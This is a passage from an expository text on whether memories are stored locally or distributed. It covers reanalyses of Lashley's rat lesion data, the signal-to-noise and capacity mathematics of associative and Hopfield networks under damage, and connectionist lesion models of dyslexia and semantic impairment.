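| 11.6–14.9% | Parietal with frontal or temporal | 4 | More (p = .014) |
| 11.6–14.9% | Little or no parieto-occipital damage | 4 | No significant change |

Each *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if surgery had no effect. The second group probably improved because of extra practice, since its rats had already relearned the maze once before surgery.

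The last three rows compare lesions of similar size in different places, and only the rats with parietal damage did worse. The last two groups are very small, with four rats each, but the contrast between them is about as clear as it could be. The statistical test compares every score from before surgery with every score from after it. The parietal group's *p* value of .014 is 1/70, the lowest possible with four scores before and four after, so every score after surgery must have been worse than every score before it. In the other group of four, the comparisons split 6.5 to 9.5, close to the even split expected by chance.

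The test normally requires two separate groups of animals, but Thomas compared the same rats before and after surgery. He defended this choice by pointing out that the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.035). He also admitted that his conclusion was complicated by the five rats with the smallest lesions, which showed no loss even though they too had parieto-occipital damage. The amount of damage must therefore have mattered to some extent even within the special region.

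Lashley had come close to noticing the same pattern. Some of his rats lost as much as 31% of their cortex and still made few errors, and his combined diagram of their lesions shows that much of the parietal region was undamaged. He dismissed this because the same regions were also intact in many rats that lost the habit. But that only shows that damage elsewhere can abolish the habit too, which is consistent with Thomas's claim that it takes much more damage elsewhere to do so.

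Thomas thought that Lashley had relied on the most obvious trends in his data, and noted that Lashley lacked the statistical tests available in 1970. Lashley's expectations may also have contributed. According to W. W. Norton, Lashley and Shepherd Franz found little evidence of localised functions in their first papers on rats with brain lesions, published in 1917, which is what Franz's earlier work had led them to expect.

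Thomas had sorted the rats long after Lashley published their scores, so his result needed to be tested in a new experiment. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, trained 22 rats in Maze III, following Lashley's procedure as closely as they could. They divided the rats into four groups matched on their scores before surgery. Six rats received lesions of the parietal cortex, six of the medial frontal cortex (on the inner surface near the front), and five of the frontal pole (the front tip of the brain). The other five had a sham operation, in which the surgeon drilled the skull but removed no cortex.

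Rats with parietal or medial frontal lesions made significantly more errors after surgery than before it, and more than rats with frontal-pole lesions or sham operations. The frontal-pole and sham groups did about equally well, and both made slightly fewer errors than before surgery. The parietal lesions covered only about 5 to 10% of the cortex, and frontal-pole lesions of comparable size had no detectable effect, so equipotentiality looks false for retention of this maze.

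The exact location of the damage that caused the deficit is less certain because all the parietal rats and five of the six medial frontal rats also had some damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This damage was slight in most of the parietal rats, but cutting connections between regions could have caused some of the deficit.

The losses were small compared with those Lashley had found after lesions above 15%. Thomas and Weir suggested a new version of Hunter's argument as an explanation. The correct route through Maze III alternates between right and left turns. A rat could learn to alternate its turns using the position of its own body, or it could learn to recognise and avoid the blind alleys using cues outside its body. It probably does both. Research on monkeys had linked frontal damage to trouble with body-position cues and parietal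 damage to trouble with external cues. A rat that could no longer use one kind of cue could still use the other, so it would get worse without losing the habit altogether.

They offered this as a suggestion that needed further tests. If it is right, two specialised regions produce part of the gradual decline that Lashley attributed to the cortex as a whole. The evidence concerns only retention. Thomas found too few rats and lesion sizes in Lashley's 1929 learning data to carry out the same analysis, and the similar averages for three cortical areas in 1933 do not settle whether the explanation also applies to learning.

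### Where the two principles stand now

Lashley's principles lasted longer in textbooks than the evidence justified. Thomas and Weir named four books from the early 1970s that still reported the Maze III retention results with little or no criticism. Later researchers still occasionally invoked mass action and equipotentiality, largely to explain how people and animals recover from brain damage.

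Recovery makes it hard to infer what a brain region does from the effects of losing it. Mogensen (2011) notes in *Reorganization of the Injured Brain* that impairments from an injury to one region usually shrink or disappear with time. Another area may have taken over the lost region's job, which would support equipotentiality, but a rat with several kinds of cue could also recover by relying on one it had previously neglected. Lashley's measure of retention makes these explanations hard to separate, because his rats were relearning the maze while he counted their errors.

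Few neuroscientists would now argue that all parts of the cortex are interchangeable or that a memory sits in one spot. Work on rats' whiskers suggests that the parts are not interchangeable even within a single area. When a rat learns a task with one whisker, the skill transfers to another whisker to the extent that the two produce overlapping patterns of activity in the cortex, with a correlation of 0.98 between overlap and transfer. The memory seems to be spread over many cells, but their location matters.

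Experimenters can now also label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something and reactivate them later, which can bring back the learned response. The labelled neurons for one memory are found in several brain regions, so a memory can extend over many cells in regions that do different jobs. Whether the same cells and connections also store other memories is a separate question. Connectionists later answered it by building networks that stored more than one memory in the same units and connections.

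## Why does a memory stored in shared connections fade instead of failing?

In the 1960s, the hologram gave researchers a physical example of a memory that doesn't store each item in a separate place. A hologram is a photographic plate that records how light from a scene interferes with a second beam. Every part of the plate receives light from the whole scene, so a broken piece still reproduces it all, though less sharply. One plate can also hold several scenes.

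In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram an attractive model of memory. Willshaw later wrote that in Edinburgh, from 1967 to 1972, they were looking for ways to store information "in a nonlocal fashion", particularly ways that could work in nerve tissue.

An *associative memory* recalls an item from a cue, such as part of the item or something paired with it. The simplest kind uses only multiplication and addition, so a short calculation shows how damage affects it.

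### Two items in the same weights

Suppose eight input units, each set to +1 or −1, connect to one output unit, and each connection has a number called its *weight*. To recall something, the network multiplies each input by its connection's weight and adds the results. The output is +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

To store an item, the network multiplies each connection's input by the desired output and adds the product to that connection's weight. The weight rises if the two have the same sign and falls if their signs differ. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, traces rules of this kind to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a pattern of neural activity changes connections in ways that make the pattern more stable.

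The table stores two items, with an output of +1 for a rose and −1 for a lemon. The input patterns come from an example by McClelland and Rumelhart, who used them in a slightly different network.

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose (output +1) | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| Lemon (output −1) | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| Weight | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

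The rose pattern gives a total of +8 and the lemon pattern gives −8, so both answers are right. Each weight is the sum of what the two items contributed, so no weight belongs to the rose or the lemon alone. McClelland and Rumelhart compare this to what Lashley in 1950 called a kind of "algebraic summation".

If we destroy unit 2, the totals shrink to +6 and −6. Destroying units 3 and 5 as well reduces them to +2 and −2, and both answers are still right. Destroying unit 8 then reduces both totals to zero, and the network loses both items at once. Destroying units 1, 4, 6 and 7 makes no difference, because the two items' contributions cancelled there.

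These two patterns agree at four units and differ at four, so neither disturbs the recall of the other. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains why a network can also store many patterns that don't balance so exactly. Storing a pattern changes many weights very slightly. When the same pattern returns, all the small changes push in the right direction and add up. When an unrelated pattern appears, some of the changes help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel, and the remainder is noise.

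### Signal and noise

Now let the network have *N* inputs and *P* stored items. Item *k* has inputs *x*ₖⱼ (one for each input unit *j*) and a desired output *y*ₖ, all of them +1 or −1 at random. The weight from unit *j* is

wⱼ = y₁x₁ⱼ + y₂x₂ⱼ + … + y_P x_Pⱼ.

To recall item 1, the network multiplies each weight by *x*₁ⱼ and adds over all the inputs. Since *x*₁ⱼ times itself is always 1, the total is

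h = N y₁ + (the sum of yₖ xₖⱼ x₁ⱼ over all the other items k and all the inputs j).

The part *N y*₁ is the signal, which always has the right sign and has size *N*. The rest is noise from the other items. It is a sum of (*P* − 1)*N* terms, each as likely to be +1 as −1, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of √((*P* − 1)*N*).

If damage removes a fraction *f* of the input units, both parts lose the terms from those units. The signal falls to (1 − *f*)*N* and the standard deviation of the noise to √((*P* − 1)(1 − *f*)*N*). Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

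√((1 − f)N / (P − 1)).

Removing half the inputs halves the signal. But it also reduces the noise by 29%, so the ratio falls by only 29%.

An output bit is wrong when the noise opposes the signal and exceeds it. The noise is a sum of many small random terms, so it roughly follows a normal curve, and the chance of an error is the area of the curve's tail beyond the signal-to-noise ratio. The table gives this chance for 1,000 inputs and 101 stored items.

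| Inputs removed | Signal | Typical noise | Ratio | Wrong output bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 316 | 3.16 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 224 | 2.24 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 200 | 141 | 1.41 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 16% |

The network has lost nine tenths of its inputs and still gets 84% of its output bits right, compared with 50% for guessing. The curve has no threshold, although most of the loss in accuracy comes late.

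The same calculation covers several other kinds of damage. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (Bhattacharjee and Martin, 2025) analyses a family of networks whose simplest member stores patterns by this rule. It found that deleting connections at random reduces the number of patterns a network can recall to a given accuracy in proportion to the share deleted. Keeping only the sign of each weight, so that every weight becomes +1 or −1, multiplies that number by 2/π, or about 0.64, which is about the same loss as deleting 36% of the connections.

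Their formula also includes errors in the cue, and tolerance of these errors is also called graceful degradation. Flipping 10% of the input bits multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.8, the same effect as removing 36% of the inputs. In this memory, unlike in the network of Jets and Sharks, tolerance of bad cues and tolerance of damage occur together because both come from adding up many weak contributions, as a vote among many separate rules also does.

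The calculation assumes that the stored patterns are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues point out that real items often resemble each other, and that a network then generalises between them. Training it on the fact that chimpanzees like onions also strengthens, to some extent, the response that gorillas like onions. The overlap between similar patterns doesn't average out to zero, so similar items have more interference than unrelated ones even before any damage. McClelland and Rumelhart's network gave a blend of dog and cat when cued with part of the visual pattern they shared. Damage that destroyed the distinguishing inputs would cause the same confusion while leaving an unrelated item, such as a bagel, easy to recall. The claim that damage lowers performance uniformly across items is therefore strictly true only for unrelated patterns, and only on average.

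### One slot for each item

A memory that keeps each item in its own slot, like the local scheme for the rose, lemon, lily and mint, loses items on average in proportion to the slots deleted. Deleting 30% of the slots at random leaves about 70% of the items.

To compare the two memories on one scale, we assume that the slot store outputs random bits for a lost item and so gets half of them right. The table also includes a store with ten copies of each item in separate slots. This is a fairer comparison because the shared memory uses 1,000 weights for each output bit, while a store with one slot for each of 101 items uses only 101 elements per bit.

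| Share destroyed | Wrong bits, shared memory | Wrong bits, one slot per item | Wrong bits, ten slots per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 8% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 45% | 17% |

The shared memory does far better than the store with single slots, but the store with ten copies does about as well as the shared memory, or better, at every level of damage shown. The scoring doesn't explain its advantage, since both spread the risk over about 1,000 elements for each bit. The slot store also needs a way to find the right slot from a cue, which the table leaves out and which is built into the shared memory. That is a good reason to prefer the shared memory as a model of recall, but it is unrelated to the shape of the curve.

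If we count only items recalled without any error, the shared memory is more fragile than the store with single slots. Suppose each item has 100 output bits. The undamaged shared memory recalls about 92% of its items perfectly. This falls to 66% after it loses 30% of its inputs and to 28% after it loses half, whereas the slot store with half its slots lost still has half its items intact. At 80% damage, the shared memory recalls almost nothing perfectly, while the slot store keeps one item in five.

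Testing each item separately would still tell the two stores apart. After 30% damage, the store with one slot per item keeps most items intact and loses the rest, while the shared memory keeps every item but has a few wrong bits scattered across many of them.

### A distributed memory that collapses

In the memory described so far, activity passes once from the inputs to the output. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which each unit's output becomes part of the input to every other unit. The weights are again sums of products. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a partial or corrupted version, and its units switch between +1 and −1 until they settle into a stable state. Storage in this network is about as distributed as it can be, since every pattern uses every unit and every connection.

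Hopfield concluded from simulations and a rough noise calculation that such a network works until the number of patterns reaches between 0.1 and 0.2 times the number of units, and then gets worse quickly. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to show that the limit for very large networks is about 0.138 patterns per unit. Just below this limit, the network settles into a state with about 1.5% of its bits wrong. Above it, no lasting state resembles the stored pattern. Sompolinsky calls this loss of memory "catastrophic" because the share of wrong bits jumps to 50%, which is chance.

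Damage can push a network over this limit. If a network has 1,000 units and 50 patterns, its load is 0.05 patterns per unit, and recall is practically perfect. Removing units raises the load, because the remaining weights still encode what is left of the same 50 patterns. The load reaches the limit of 0.138 when about 362 units remain.

The table compares this with a memory that holds the same number of patterns but recalls them in one pass. The Hopfield network's figures come from solving Amit and colleagues' equations at each load.

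| Units left | Wrong bits, one pass | Wrong bits, Hopfield network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 363 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 350 | 0.4% | 50% |

An experimenter who stopped with 400 units left would report an extremely damage-resistant memory. Removing another 50 would destroy all 50 patterns together. A real network of this size wouldn't collapse at exactly 362 units, since the theory describes very large networks. Amit and colleagues note that some states resembling a pattern may survive beyond the limit, but a little random noise in the units would soon dislodge the network from them.

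The memory with one pass has the same kind of weights and no cliff, so the collapse must come from the way the Hopfield network uses its weights. Sompolinsky attributes it to strong nonlinearity (each unit turns its total into a plain +1 or −1) and abundant feedback. Amit and colleagues' equation for the settled state shows how these work together. It is

m = erf(m / √(2αr)),

where *m* is the agreement between the network's state and the stored pattern (1 if perfect, 0 if no better than chance), *α* is the number of patterns per unit, and erf is the error function, which comes from the normal curve. The quantity *r* measures how much the state resembles all the *other* stored patterns, with a value of 1 for the resemblance expected by chance.

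Because *m* appears on both sides of the equation, errors weaken the signal on the next pass and so cause more errors. If *r* stayed at 1, this feedback alone would not make *m* drop suddenly. Instead, *m* would decline smoothly, reaching zero at a load of 2/π, or about 0.64.

In fact *r* grows. A unit usually goes wrong because the other patterns pushed it the wrong way, so each error makes the state slightly more like those patterns, and they push harder on the next pass. At a load of 0.138, *r* has risen to about 1.5. With any more load, errors keep causing more errors until nothing of the original pattern remains. This can happen only because the patterns share connections.

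The result also depends on how recall is scored. Other physicists had proved that the exact patterns are stable only if there are fewer than *N*/(2 ln *N*) of them, which seemed to contradict Hopfield. Amit and colleagues showed that both results were right, because a network storing far too many patterns to recall exactly can still recall them with a few errors. In the damaged network with 50 patterns, exact recall starts to fail when about 650 units remain, but recall doesn't collapse until 362 remain.

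### Cutting connections instead of removing units

Removing a unit destroys all its connections, but an experimenter can also cut connections at random and leave every unit in place. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada report in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth* that Sompolinsky studied this kind of damage in 1986 and found that a thinned-out network can store more patterns per remaining connection than a fully connected one. Cutting half the connections therefore reduces capacity by less than half.

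The difference becomes large when few connections remain. Mimura and colleagues' theory gives a limit of 2/π (about 0.64) patterns for each connection a unit has left, compared with 0.138 in the full network. *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) gives a lower figure for highly thinned networks, about 0.4, which is still well above 0.138.

For a network with 1,000 units and 50 patterns, solving Mimura and colleagues' equations puts the collapse at the point where about 23% of the connections remain. If the experimenter removes whole units instead, the collapse comes when about 36% of the units remain. The drop is also smaller when connections are cut, because 5 to 6% of the bits are already wrong just before the collapse, compared with 1.5% when units are removed. In these equations, missing connections add noise of their own, but feedback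 amplifies only the noise from the other patterns, which makes up less of the total as cutting continues. Mimura and colleagues' theory agreed well with their simulations of 3,000 units with 10%, 30% and all of the connections left, although the patterns in those simulations had only a tenth of the units active.

These results assume that a cut removes the connection between two units in both directions. Sompolinsky notes that if the two directions are cut independently, a large network may never settle. When the resulting imbalance is small enough, the network's state wanders chaotically but stays close to the stored pattern, so averaging its activity over time can still recover much of the memory.

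How much a network can still store also depends on which connections it loses. Mimura and colleagues compared cutting connections at random with cutting the weakest. When only a small fraction *c* of the connections remains, the network that kept its strongest connections can store about 2|ln *c*| times as many patterns as the randomly cut one. For *c* = 1%, that is about nine times.

Concentrated damage can also have different effects from scattered damage. Hinton and colleagues expected distributed representations to sit inside specialised modules, which they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Scattered damage to a module would blur everything in it, while a lesion that removed the whole module would delete one kind of knowledge and leave the others alone, as people usually expect from local storage.

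### Load and spare capacity

A Hopfield network that stores *P* patterns collapses when damage reduces it to about *P*/0.138 units, so the fuller it was before the damage, the smaller the fraction of its units it can lose. The table gives the result for a network that starts with 1,000 units.

| Patterns stored | Units left at collapse | Units the network can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 93% |
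| 50 | 362 | 64% |
| 100 | 725 | 28% |
| 130 | 942 | 6% |

All four networks distribute their patterns in the same way, over all their units and connections, and differ only in spare capacity. In a typical experiment, the first would seem almost indestructible, while the last would fail after damage that most experimenters would call slight.

How full a network is depends on how many units are active in each pattern, as well as on the number of patterns. Sompolinsky describes a version of Willshaw's memory in which each pattern activates only a few units, and each connection records whether its two units were ever active together. It can store far more of these sparse patterns than a Hopfield network can store of its half-active ones, so a number of patterns that overloads a Hopfield network may use little of the capacity of a Willshaw network of the same size.

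Averaging over Hopfield networks with different loads would hide the point at which each network abruptly fails, just as averaging over rats could have hidden breaking points in Lashley's data. Damaging a single network step by step would reveal that point, but the experimenter would also need to know how much the network was storing when the damage began.

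## What happened when connectionists damaged their own networks?

Lashley could measure a lesion and count a rat's errors, but he could not check how the rat had stored the maze. In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every weight. In 1978 the psychologist C. C. Wood repeated Lashley's experiments on a memory model that James Anderson, Jack Silverstein, Stephen Ritz and Randall Jones had published a year earlier. Like the memory that held the rose and the lemon, their model stores each item by adding its contribution to the same weights.

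Wood's lesions of one distributed memory produced evidence for both sides of the old argument about the cortex. Some results looked like mass action and equipotentiality. Performance fell with the amount removed, and it mattered little which units were lost. Other results looked like localisation, because losing a particular unit harmed some responses and spared the rest.

For example, suppose eight input units connect to two output units, one that distinguishes plums from cherries and one that distinguishes boots from lamps. Each input is either +1 or −1 in every pattern. Plum and cherry differ only at unit 1, while boot and lamp differ at units 5 to 8. If the network stores the items by adding the products of input and output values, the relevant output receives a total of +2 for plum, −2 for cherry, +8 for boot and −8 for lamp.

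Destroying unit 1 reduces both fruit totals to zero, so the network can no longer distinguish plums from cherries, but boots and lamps are unaffected. Destroying units 5 to 8 one at a time, in any order, reduces the boot and lamp totals from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0. An experimenter would find a critical spot for fruit and mass action for boots and lamps, even though the network stored all four items by the same rule.

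The psychologist Paul Dean disputed Wood's interpretation in 1980, and Wood defended it in a reply. In the example, a defender of lesion experiments could say that the result isn't misleading, because unit 1 is the only unit that separates the two fruits. A sceptic could answer that unit 1 is also part of the patterns for boot and lamp, and that someone who saw only the deficit might think it was where the network stores fruit. Both would be right, because the lesion shows which unit the network needs to make a discrimination but not how it represents the items.

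### Relearning after damage

In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two volumes that made connectionism famous. They presented graceful degradation as a natural property of connectionist networks, although the Hopfield network's sudden collapse shows that not every distributed memory degrades gracefully.

In their chapter, Hinton and colleagues wrote that the best psychological evidence for distributed representations was how closely their strengths and weaknesses matched those of the human mind. By this more demanding standard, a damaged network should decline gradually and make the same kinds of mistakes as a damaged brain.

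In the same volumes, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described an early test, which *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) summarises. The network learned to turn the letters of 20 three-letter words into their meanings, using 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. When they removed single intermediate units, only 1.4% of the responses were wrong. If each intermediate unit had represented one word, removing one would have made 5% of the responses wrong.

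After the damage, 59% of the network's wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word rather than a blurred version of the right meaning. These other words resembled the right one in spelling or meaning more often than would be expected by chance.

Hinton and Sejnowski also studied recovery. They added random noise to the weights, which reduced correct responses from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then trained the network again. It relearned much faster than it had learned originally. When they left two words out of the retraining, those words recovered too, from 30% to 90% correct. Hinton and Sejnowski had paired words with meanings at random, so the other 18 words contained no clue to the meanings of the two omitted words.

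The recovery came from the shared weights. Retraining on 18 words removes some of the noise from every weight those words use, and the two missing words use the same weights. For a simple network that only multiplies and adds, we can calculate the size of this effect. If each output has *n* weights, and the network relearns *r* unrelated patterns by small corrections, the squared error on any other random pattern falls on average by the fraction

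r / n.

Each relearned pattern corrects the noise along one direction in the *n*-dimensional space of possible weights, and the other patterns lie partly along the corrected directions. Relearning 18 patterns removes 18% of the squared error on the others if there are 100 weights, and 90% if there are 20. Hinton and Sejnowski's network was more complicated, so this calculation is only a rough guide to it.

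This test can distinguish a network whose words share connections from a store that keeps ten copies of each word in separate slots, even if both decline smoothly under damage. In the store, repairing the slots for 18 words would do nothing for the other two. But recovery without practice shows only that the words share some damaged part. Even if each word had its own slot, the damage could have blurred the letters before they reached the slots, and practice with 18 words could then sharpen the letters for all 20.

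### A network that misreads words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "ocean" for *river*. They nearly always make visual errors too, such as "sandals" for *scandal*, and they usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice note that the standard theories, which represented reading as boxes joined by arrows, could not explain why these symptoms occur together. The simplest explanation was that the brain areas corresponding to several boxes happen to lie close together, so one injury tends to damage them all.

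Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice looked for a common cause in a larger network, which they published in 1991. It read 40 short words for indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Plaut and Shallice describe its four groups of units:

- 28 letter units, each standing for one letter in one position
- 40 intermediate units between the letters and the meanings
- 68 meaning units for features such as "has legs" or "found on farms", about 15 of which were on for each word
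- 60 clean-up units, which received connections from the meaning units and sent connections back

The clean-up units made each word's meaning an *attractor*, a stable pattern towards which similar patterns move. The letters only had to produce a rough version of the meaning, and feedback between the meaning and clean-up units then corrected it over several steps. Training took about 1,000 passes through the 40 words.

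Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights. They applied each type of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time. They counted an output as a response if its cosine with some word's meaning was above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) and at least 0.05 higher than its cosine with any other word's meaning. Otherwise, they recorded an omission.

They counted an error as visual if the two words shared at least one letter in the same position, and as semantic if the words came from the same category. The last column of the table, calculated from the similarities among the 40 words, gives the mix of errors a network would make by picking wrong words at random.

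| Error | Example | Share under random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | *cat* read as "cot" | 30% |
| Semantic only | *cat* read as "dog" | 12% |
| Both | *cat* read as "rat" | 6% |
| Neither | *cat* read as "mug" | 52% |

Nearly every type of lesion produced a higher ratio of visual, semantic and mixed errors to unrelated errors than random guessing would. The only exception was cutting the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. Damage near the letter units tended to cause visual errors and damage near the meaning units tended to cause semantic ones, but even lesions confined to the clean-up loop caused more visual errors than expected by chance. A single lesion almost anywhere in the network could therefore produce the combination of errors seen in patients.

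There were also more mixed errors than two independent causes would produce. If a network makes *V* purely visual and *S* purely semantic errors, the expected number of mixed errors is

M = V s / (1 − s) + S v / (1 − v),

where *v* is the share of word pairs that look alike (0.36) and *s* is the share that are alike in meaning (0.18). The first term counts visual errors that happen to land in the right category, and the second counts semantic errors that happen to share a letter. With 100 errors of each pure kind, the formula predicts about 78 mixed ones. The network exceeded its predicted number for every type of lesion but one.

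These errors are better evidence of how the network works than its average accuracy is. A store with one slot per word, searched by spelling, could also produce visual errors, because if the slot for *cat* were missing, the search might end at *cot*. But a search by spelling would not explain the answer "dog", which is related to *cat* in meaning.

### The same damage with different scores

The network's decline depended heavily on which connections it lost. Removing 30% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units left 35.3% of responses correct, while removing all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40% correct. Hinton and Shallice had included only a quarter of the possible connections between groups, so the first lesion removed about 84 connections and the second about 1,020, yet the first did slightly more harm.

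Even a fully trained distributed network can thus badly violate mass action. Its early connections have no clean-up stage of their own, and every word has to pass through them. A curve that pooled connections across the network would hide the difference between damage to these connections and damage elsewhere.

The score also depended on the test. After the lesion that left the network 40% correct, the other 60% of trials were all omissions. But in 87.5% of those omissions, the output was closer to the right word than to any of the other seven words in its category. If the network had only had to choose among those eight words, it would have scored about 92.5%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

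Such knowledge did not always survive. After damage to the early connections, only 49% of the omissions were closest to the right word in the category. The two lesions produced similar numbers of correct responses but left very different amounts of usable information.

Another result shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from a single damaged system. When Hinton and Shallice lesioned the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, one version of the network still got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist who found a patient like this might suspect a separate store for food. The effect did not appear in a second version, which they had trained on the same words from different random starting weights.

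Plaut and Shallice tested how much the original result depended on such details by varying the network's architecture, learning procedure and method of responding. They traced the symptoms to four properties: distributed representations of spelling and meaning, learning by gradual correction, attractors for word meanings, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. Distributed representation was only part of the explanation.

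### Losing knowledge of living things

Some people with brain damage can no longer identify animals and plants but still recognise tools and furniture. Others have the opposite problem. This pattern, in which each of two cases loses an ability that the other keeps, is called a *double dissociation*. If researchers found only the first kind of patient, they could suppose that identifying living things is harder than identifying objects like tools, and so suffers first from any damage. The second kind of patient makes that explanation difficult, so neuropsychologists have often inferred that separate parts of the mind, or *modules*, support the two abilities.

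Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A computational model of semantic memory impairment*, tested an idea proposed by Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues. Warrington's group suggested that the brain divides knowledge into what things look like and what they do or are for, rather than having the more obvious separate stores for living and non-living things. People recognise a leopard mainly by its appearance, while the use of a desk matters more to what it is.

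To estimate the difference, Farah and McClelland asked 42 students to underline parts of dictionary definitions. Half marked descriptions of appearance, and half marked descriptions of function. The definitions of living things had 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, while those of non-living things had only 1.4.

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, and 80 for meanings, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. The name and picture units were connected only through the meaning units. Farah and McClelland trained the network to produce the name of each of ten living and ten non-living things from its picture, and the picture from its name. The patterns representing the items were random, and the two categories differed systematically only in how many visual and functional units they used.

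| | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| Visual units per item | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Functional units per item | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Meaning lost with all visual units | 88% | 58% |
| Meaning lost with all functional units | 12% | 42% |

The last two rows, calculated from the first two, suggest how lesions should affect the network. Farah and McClelland destroyed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 99% of the units in one group, repeating each lesion five times on a fresh copy of the network. Damage to the visual units impaired naming and matching more for living things than for non-living things, and the gap widened as the damage increased. Damage to the functional units impaired performance only on non-living things. The network showed a double dissociation between living and non-living things even though it had no separate store for either.

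Patients who cannot identify animals often also forget facts that have nothing to do with appearance, such as which animal provides wool, and this had seemed to rule this explanation out. Farah and McClelland found the same problem in their network. After they damaged the visual units, the undamaged functional units settled into worse patterns than before, especially for living things.

They explained this by a "critical mass" effect. Each unit depends on the others in its pattern to reach the right level of activity, so when most of the units representing a living thing are gone, the few that remain don't get enough support. The same mutual support let the network tolerate small losses, because the remaining units could compensate for a missing neighbour.

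In a further experiment, Farah and McClelland cut different proportions of the connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. The network understood the names of non-living things better with all these connections cut than with 80% of them cut. The remaining 20% apparently sent such distorted signals that they prevented the functional units from restoring the right meaning. The score at 80% damage therefore doesn't measure what the surviving connections contributed, since their effect was to lower it.

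The training method also affected how well the network withstood damage. Farah and McClelland normally shrank all the weights by 2% after each pass through the training set, a procedure called *weight decay*, which they expected to spread the work over more connections. When they trained the same network without weight decay, damage was much more harmful, but the double dissociation remained.

### Dissociations and modules

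Farah and McClelland's network still had two separate groups of meaning units, so the double dissociation reflected a real division, though not the one it suggested. In 1995 David Plaut examined a network with no such division. It came from his work with Shallice and pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some lesions impaired its performance more on abstract words than on concrete ones, and others did the reverse, although the network had no separate part for either kind of word.

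Damage affected concrete and abstract words differently because concrete words had more features of meaning, which supported each other and gave the words stronger attractors. When damage to the path from letters to meanings produced a poor first version of a concrete word's meaning, the clean-up units could often repair it. Abstract words depended less on this repair, so severe damage to the clean-up units hurt concrete words more. The advantage for concrete words was also the more common pattern in patients, and Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient who read abstract words better.

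Plaut also found that lesions of the same type and severity had different effects depending on which random connections they removed. An unusual patient might therefore differ from others because of which connections an injury happened to destroy, not because it destroyed a different module. This is especially a problem for neuropsychologists who study rare patients one at a time.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in the same year that many dissociations in networks arose because the networks were small. They used a task with a rule and some exceptions, as in English spelling. The network had to copy eight bits, but if the first four were all 0 or all 1, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible patterns, 224 follow the rule and 32 are exceptions. In small networks, some lesions impaired performance on the rule more, and others impaired performance on the exceptions more. This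 double dissociation disappeared in larger networks, where lesions impaired performance on the exceptions more.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, used this task to find out what individual units had learned. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 units between input and output, and removed those units one at a time. On average, about five of the 16 lesions per network hurt performance on the exceptions more than on the rule, and about four did the reverse. Removing a single unit could cause errors on anything from none to all of the exceptions.

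Medler and colleagues then examined the units in one of the networks. Ten units each coded a single input bit, and removing one of these usually harmed performance on the rule. Three coded the exceptional patterns, and removing one of these harmed performance on the exceptions. They could not interpret the other three, and removing those did little harm. Training had given most units a speciality, although nobody had built separate modules into the network.

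Averaging may explain part of why larger networks do not show the same dissociations. Suppose half the units handle the rule, half handle the exceptions, and a lesion destroys a quarter of them at random. With 16 units, there is about one chance in 13 that all four destroyed units have the same speciality. With 160 units, the chance that all 40 do is negligible, and nearly every lesion removes roughly equal numbers of both, so the dissociation would vanish even though every unit was still specialised.

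A large network can therefore decline smoothly and evenly after scattered damage, with no dissociations, even if many of its units are specialised. To detect that specialisation, an experimenter would have to choose units by what they do, or find lesions that hit units of the same kind. Bullinaria and Chater's result is still a good reason to distrust striking deficits in tiny networks such as Wood's.

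The errors caused by removing a unit can also reveal only part of what it does. Medler and colleagues trained another network to judge four kinds of logical argument. One unit responded to both "if … then" and "not both … and" arguments, but removing it caused errors only on the "if … then" ones, presumably because other units could handle the rest.

A modular system also doesn't have to produce the deficits that its modules would suggest. Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they knew, and argued that a double dissociation in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules. Inferring modules from dissociations is therefore unreliable, because dissociations can arise without the modules they suggest and can fail to reveal modules that exist.

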